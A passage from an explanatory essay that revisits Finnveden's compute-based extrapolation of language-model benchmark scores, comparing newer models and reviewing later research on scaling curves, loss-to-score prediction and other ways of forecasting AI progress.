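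The assumed maximum matters more as scores get close to it. People get about 95 per cent on HellaSwag, according to *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026). If that is the maximum, GPT-4 has already reached it. On Winogrande, 90 per cent of the way to Finnveden's maximum is an accuracy of 94.1 per cent, 6.6 points above GPT-4. With the human score as the maximum, it's 89.6 per cent, only 2.1 points above. Because a guess about the maximum can triple the remaining distance, a forecast of the compute needed to cover it can't be very precise.

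### Models from 2026 on the old tests

The *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* sequence on LessWrong contains only the 2020 post and two updates, and Finnveden doesn't seem to have published a third. But some developers still report their base models' results on the old benchmarks, so a rough comparison is possible. The calculations here are new and not Finnveden's.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Flash and Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the American company Arcee. All three are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. Training compute is therefore about 6 × active parameters × training tokens. V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion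 tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's figure.

The numbers in brackets are how many solved examples the prompt contained. PaLM's scores on HellaSwag and on TriviaQA (a set of trivia questions) come from *PaLM-E* (2023), a later Google paper.

| Model | Training FLOP | HellaSwag | Winogrande | DROP | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 83.6 (1) | 85.1 (5) | 70.8 (1) | 81.4 (1) |
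| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 (estimate) | 95.3 (10) | 87.5 (5) | 80.9 (3) | – |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 1.3 × 10^24 | 90.1 (5) | 80.8 (5) | – | 83.3 (5) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 85.7 (0) | 79.5 (0) | 88.6 (1) | 82.8 (5) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 | 88.0 (0) | 81.5 (0) | 88.7 (1) | 85.6 (5) |

Winogrande scores show little progress over four years. All three newer models score below PaLM, and V4-Pro's normalised score is only 0.64. On DROP, however, V4-Flash beats GPT-4 by nearly 8 points with about an eighth of the compute.

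The Chinchilla formula gives Trinity, with 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens, a reducible loss of 0.23, the same as PaLM's. If loss determined scores, the two models should do about equally well. They do on TriviaQA, but Trinity is 6.5 points ahead on HellaSwag and 4.3 points behind on Winogrande, where both had five examples. Winogrande's pronoun puzzles may depend more on how many parameters are used for each token than on how much text the model has seen. Or newer training data, which has more code and mathematics in it, may not help with them. It's also unclear whether a formula for ordinary networks should count only the active parameters of a sparse model like Trinity.

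The two DeepSeek models are easier to compare, because the company tested them in the same way and trained them on nearly the same amount of text. The formula's reducible loss falls by a quarter from Flash to Pro, as it does from GPT-3 to PaLM. But Winogrande accuracy rose by only 2.0 points from Flash to Pro, compared with 7.4 from GPT-3 to PaLM. Flash starts at a normalised score of about 0.60, where a sigmoid should still be climbing quickly, and an equal step along the curve would have taken Pro to about 86 per cent instead of 81.5. Finnveden had worried that the sigmoids would level off too soon, but on Winogrande progress slowed sooner than the sigmoid predicted.

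The prompts could explain part of this. DeepSeek gave no examples on HellaSwag or Winogrande, while GPT-3 was given fifty on Winogrande. For PaLM, however, going from one example to five raised the score by only 1.4 points. The test questions have also been online for years, and leaks into the training data would raise scores. That possibility makes the HellaSwag and TriviaQA gains less trustworthy, but it can't explain a low score on Winogrande.

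A newer DeepSeek model raises doubts about using loss to predict these scores at all. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model predicts text from the company's own documents, code and academic material better than V4-Pro does, but scores slightly lower on HellaSwag (87.2) and DROP (87.9). The differences are small and the text is specialised, but near the top of these tests, models that predict text better don't reliably score higher. The report leaves out Winogrande and TriviaQA.

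### Cost and automation by late 2026

None of the models in the table can settle the main cost forecast. Finnveden thought near-best scores were unlikely before 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, and V4-Pro used only 31 times as much as GPT-3. GPT-4 came closest to the 100-fold increase at which he would have been somewhat surprised to see such scores. Its average of 0.87 on four tests is some evidence against that forecast, though its scores on Winogrande and DROP were clearly still short of the best possible. Money for larger runs is growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year, although that figure is for the company's total compute spending, not the price of one training run.

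Text turned out to be less of an obstacle than Finnveden feared. In 2020 he was confident that people could find about ten times as much text as Common Crawl's trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, including images and some repeated material, which is as much as he thought the 100,000-fold model would need.

Running costs were also lower than forecast, mainly because developers stopped making the active part of the network bigger. Finnveden had hoped for less than a cent per word. At OpenAI's 2020 price per parameter, a model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters would produce about 640 words for a cent, before any savings from cheaper hardware. But newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer, which Sirovatka and colleagues put at tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens. At the same price, 100,000 tokens would cost about $1.10.

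In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden called near-best scores a very shaky upper bound on what it would take to automate customer service, assistant work and routine coding, since companies would use whatever method was cheapest. He thought fine-tuned models of GPT-3's size could already automate some of these tasks. The upper bound has held up well. DeepSeek describes V4.1-Flash as fully capable of everyday coding and office workflows, but says a gap remains on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. The model has at most 16 billion active parameters, less than a tenth as many as GPT-3.

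It didn't get there by scoring near the maximum on the 2020 tests. After the main training on text, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to reward the model for completing large numbers of artificial office and programming tasks with software tools. The company credits the gains from this stage almost entirely to better tasks and data. Finnveden's chart has no axis for that kind of training, which can make a model much more useful while its base version's HellaSwag score stays at 87.

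## Later research and other ways of extrapolating AI progress

Researchers have since tested most of the assumptions behind Finnveden's curves, often on hundreds or thousands of models instead of eight. The results support the average trend more than they support the curves for individual benchmarks.

### Single tasks and averages

A month after Finnveden's PaLM check, Alyssa Vance tried to forecast performance on individual tasks in *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022). Google had trained PaLM in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. If some tasks are easy for language models and others are hard, a task that improves quickly between the first two sizes should also improve quickly between the last two. Vance found almost no such relationship, with a task's first gain accounting for only 4 per cent of the variation in its second (R² = 0.04). DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla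 models gave similar results.

Several commenters blamed noise. Many tasks in one of the collections have only about 100 questions, so a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Another commenter said that a single pair of steps is very little data, however many tasks it covers, because each model has its own quirks.

Vance replied that pure noise would produce a negative correlation, because the middle model's score counts towards both gains. If that model gets lucky on a task, the first gain looks too big and the second too small. The smallest Gopher models, which were mostly guessing, did show this pattern. For the others, the correlation was close to zero.

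A commenter pointed out that this implies some real signal, since something must be offsetting the noise. A simple model shows how much. Suppose each task has its own true gain, the same in both steps, which varies between tasks with variance S. Each measured score also has random error with variance V. The correlation between the two gains is then

(S − V) / (S + 2V)

The correlation is −0.5 if tasks don't really differ in how fast they improve, and zero when S equals V. PaLM's R² of 0.04 corresponds to a correlation of 0.2, if it is positive, which makes S about 1.75 times V. Tasks would then differ in how fast they improve, but the error in a single score would be almost as large as those differences.

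Vance thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel out so neatly every time. Other commenters suggested that each task follows an S-curve that rises at a different model size. A task can be flat in one step and jump in the next, or jump and then level off, so one gain is little help in predicting the other. But someone who tried to work this out mathematically found the correlation could be positive or negative, depending on how the curves were spread.

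The average could be predictable under either explanation. If 100 tasks each jump from 0 to 1 at some unknown level of compute, and these levels are spread evenly over ten orders of magnitude, about ten tasks will jump in each order of magnitude. This raises the average by about 10 percentage points each time, even though nobody can tell which task will jump next. Averaging also reduces noise. If 20 tests each have an independent error of 5 points, the error in their average is about 1 point.

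Vance's result therefore casts little doubt on Finnveden's main trend, which averages more than twenty benchmarks. It casts more doubt on a forecast of when models will master Winogrande. But averaging can't remove an error that affects every benchmark at once, such as a change in training data, and if most of the benchmarks were similarly difficult, the average itself could jump.

### Is a sigmoid the right curve?

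Under Finnveden's 2023 update, the researcher Ethan Caballero commented that sigmoids don't extrapolate the performance of neural networks accurately. The exchange appears in *All of Ethan Caballero's Comments + Replies*. His alternative was a formula that Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, had built by joining several power laws smoothly together. With one join, or "break", it is

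y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error and x is the quantity being scaled, such as compute or data. The error can't fall below a. The error above a shrinks as x^(−c₀) well before the break at d, and as x^(−(c₀+c₁)) well after it. A small f makes the change in slope abrupt. Each further break adds another factor like the last one in the formula.

Caballero and colleagues compared the broken power law with four older formulas on 20 language-related curves, and it gave the best extrapolation on 75 per cent of them. One of the older formulas, which includes Finnveden's sigmoid as a special case, wasn't the best on any. But only ten of the curves show benchmark scores, and the broken power law was best on seven of these. All ten come from one 262-million-parameter model trained on varying amounts of data. In a more relevant test, the researchers also used the broken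 power law to extrapolate from smaller GPT-3 models to larger ones.

The formula is of little use for predicting a break that hasn't happened yet. On four-digit addition, performance began to improve faster at about 415 training examples, but the researchers needed results from at least 720 to extrapolate accurately. Very precise data can reveal a gentle break in advance because the curve starts to bend early, but an abrupt break has almost no effect on the curve beforehand.

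Finnveden replied that his data were too noisy to extend a line through the last few points. A practical version of this approach might fit a separate power law to scores above 50 per cent. The idea is that how fast models improve on random guessing is a poor guide to how fast they approach the maximum score. Finnveden found this plausible. If true, it would undermine his sigmoid fit, because the top half of a sigmoid mirrors the bottom half.

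The Winogrande results show why he worried about noise. GPT-3 fell short of the assumed maximum by 0.43, PaLM by 0.28 and GPT-4 by 0.23. A power law fitted to GPT-3 and PaLM reaches a normalised score of 0.9 at about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. One fitted to PaLM and GPT-4 reaches it at about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 600 times more compute.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used far more data. The researchers gathered scores on six newer benchmarks for about 5,000 existing models and tested another 2,400 themselves. Most of these models had received further training after pretraining, the main training on text. To estimate how well such a model can score for a given amount of pretraining compute, the researchers fitted a sigmoid to the 98th percentile of scores. Unlike Finnveden, they estimated from the data where the curve starts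 and levels off.

They divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curves to one period and tested them on the next. Ideally, 98 per cent of the later models would score at or below the curve. The actual share was off by an average of 2.2 percentage points with the sigmoid, 2.4 points with a more flexible curve, and 3.6 points with a single cut-off for each benchmark that ignored compute. This is decent support for the sigmoid, though accounting for compute improved the result less than one might expect.

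Zhang and colleagues checked later models only at levels of compute that the earlier period had covered. Their result shows that the curves stayed accurate for several months, but it doesn't test extending them to much larger models, which is what Finnveden was trying to do.

Four of the six benchmarks were stable, but on hard competition mathematics, later models kept scoring above the curve. In a separate analysis of model size and date, Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that a very good 13-billion-parameter model could reach. Between the start and end of the data, this score rose from 3 to 94 per cent in mathematics and from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. A curve fitted to early mathematics scores would have been badly wrong within a few years, even for models of the same size.

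They also found that three factors explained about 95 per cent of the variation across the benchmarks, and only one clearly rose with compute. This is another reason to expect average benchmark scores to follow compute better than scores on most single tests do.

### Does loss predict scores?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores closely followed a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss, on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or jumped. This test is stricter than Finnveden's method requires, because the researchers counted sudden S-shaped improvement, which a sigmoid can fit, as a failure.

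They also found that the relationship between loss and benchmark performance depends on which text is used to measure the loss. Models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same trend on HellaSwag when the loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at HellaSwag than RedPajama models with the same loss.

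Finnveden assumed that models with equal loss do equally well on benchmarks, which GPT-3's results couldn't test. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption using more than 6,000 saved copies of models at different stages of training. The researchers changed one factor at a time and checked whether this shifted the relationship between loss on general text and loss on the benchmarks' correct answers. Training data had a large effect, model size had little or no effect, and even a very different network design made little difference.

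So the assumption looks sound for models trained on the same data, as the eight GPT-3 models were. It's much less safe for comparing GPT-3 with PaLM, GPT-4 or DeepSeek's models, which were trained on different text. That may be why Trinity Large and PaLM differ by several points on HellaSwag and Winogrande despite having the same estimated loss. One weakness is that Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the probability a model gives the right answer, not how often it picks that answer. That probability can improve smoothly while accuracy stays at chance.

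Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, now rely on this link when they use small models to choose between designs. They warn that small models are very sensitive to training settings. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't see a scaling law, but with 256 they got an accurate one. Their smallest models had 4 million parameters, far fewer than any GPT-3 model, but a trend through badly tuned small models can still mislead.

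Better data can also raise scores without more compute. In the 2025 paper *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Apple researchers trained more than 500 models and picked training documents that resembled benchmark questions. This raised scores as much as training on a strong existing dataset with 2.1 times the compute, or on unfiltered text with 4.7 times the compute. On Finnveden's chart, 4.7 times is about two-thirds of an order of magnitude.

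Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* that some forecasters, such as David Owen in 2024, fit accuracy directly against compute without using loss. Others have kept Finnveden's two steps but used a different loss. For its Llama 3 models, Meta predicted loss on the test material from compute, then predicted the score from that loss. This avoids assuming that models improve on general text and on the test together.

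That assumption is particularly weak for reasoning models. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 of them by loss on ordinary web text, and the ranking had a correlation of only 0.36 with performance on difficult science, mathematics and programming tests. The correlation rose to 0.81 when they used measures of how well each model predicted an expert's written solution.

Even a good method may be reliable only over a limited range. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, forecast how often a model would solve school mathematics problems. Forecasts from compute were reliable only if the largest model in the fit was within about two orders of magnitude of the target. Finnveden's "more likely than not" range was five to six orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3.

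### Four ways to forecast

Other forecasters have chosen different quantities to extrapolate:

| Approach | What it relates | What it can forecast | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden's curves | Benchmark scores and training compute | Scores of larger models, which anyone can check | Whether high scores mean useful work |
| Cotra's biological anchors | Brain-based compute requirements and affordable compute | A date for transformative AI | Earlier milestones that could test the forecast |
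| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | Loss and the length of text that can pass as human | A rough upper limit on the compute needed | Which skills arrive first |
| METR's task lengths | The length of tasks AI can complete and the date | When AI might handle longer tasks | What happens if spending slows |

Cotra forecast transformative AI in the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten judged about twenty years too late. She had been fairly close on spending and hardware prices, but expected better algorithms to make training only about 30 per cent more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200 per cent, a threefold improvement. She had based her estimate mainly on one study of an image recognition task that was already fairly easy, and then lowered it. She had said that this was the part of the forecast she'd researched least.

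Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective compute, which counts both the amount of computation and how efficiently it is used, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to about 230-fold. When John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of Tom Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Finnveden was also too cautious when he said he wouldn't be surprised by a 10- to 100-fold gain from algorithms in five years, since tripling every year gives about 240-fold.

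The retrospective corrects the estimate of how fast compute grew, but there is still no good way to test Cotra's estimate of how much compute transformative AI needs. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) had already criticized biological anchors in general because they forecast only the final goal, so nobody can check them against earlier milestones. Finnveden's curves are much easier to check, since each new language model provides a test.

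Barnett and Besiroglu proposed the Direct Approach, which extrapolates AI progress from loss without using benchmarks. They argue that if an expert can't tell a model's long scientific papers from real ones, the model is probably at least as capable as the people who wrote the real ones.

The reducible loss equals the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge about whether a person or the model wrote it. To go from even odds to 90 per cent confidence, the judge needs total evidence of ln 9, or about 2.2. PaLM's reducible loss is about 0.23, so roughly ten tokens would be enough. A human judge who picks up evidence 50 times more slowly would need about 500.

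Barnett and Besiroglu guessed that people are between 10 and 290 times slower than an ideal judge, and that transformative AI would have to stay convincing for about 3,000 to 140,000 tokens. With values near the middle of both ranges, the Chinchilla formula gives an estimate of roughly 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP. This is an upper limit, since a model can be very good at a job without doing it like a person. The estimate also assumes that the formula holds for about ten orders of magnitude beyond PaLM, so it's hard to rely much on it.

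METR, a group that tests AI systems, instead tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. When Astral Codex Ten published its retrospective in 2026, models could complete tasks of several hours and were approaching a full day. These tasks are closer to useful work than pronoun puzzles are. Because METR plots task length against date, the trend includes every source of progress, such as more compute, better data and new training methods. But it doesn't separate them, so it can't be used to predict the effect of another tenfold increase in compute.

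The difference became important around 2024, when models began using much more computation to reason before answering. Astral Codex Ten reported a bend in METR's trend around then. Finnveden's horizontal axis counts only pretraining, so a model that gets better by thinking for longer rises on his chart without moving to the right.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured a simple version of this effect by letting models try each problem repeatedly. With one attempt, their fitted curve levelled off at a success rate of about 14 per cent as pretraining compute increased. That ceiling disappeared when they allowed a hundred attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, although in practice someone still has to work out which answer is correct.

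Finnveden's axis also leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reported that DeepSeek used only 3.75 per cent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for its R1-Zero model. But OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

Performance in this stage also follows S-curves. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to results from the first 50,000 hours of processor time in a training run and correctly predicted the results at 100,000 hours. The curve's ceiling depended on the training method, though. With the same pretraining, using more precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised the estimated maximum success rate from 52 to 61 per cent.
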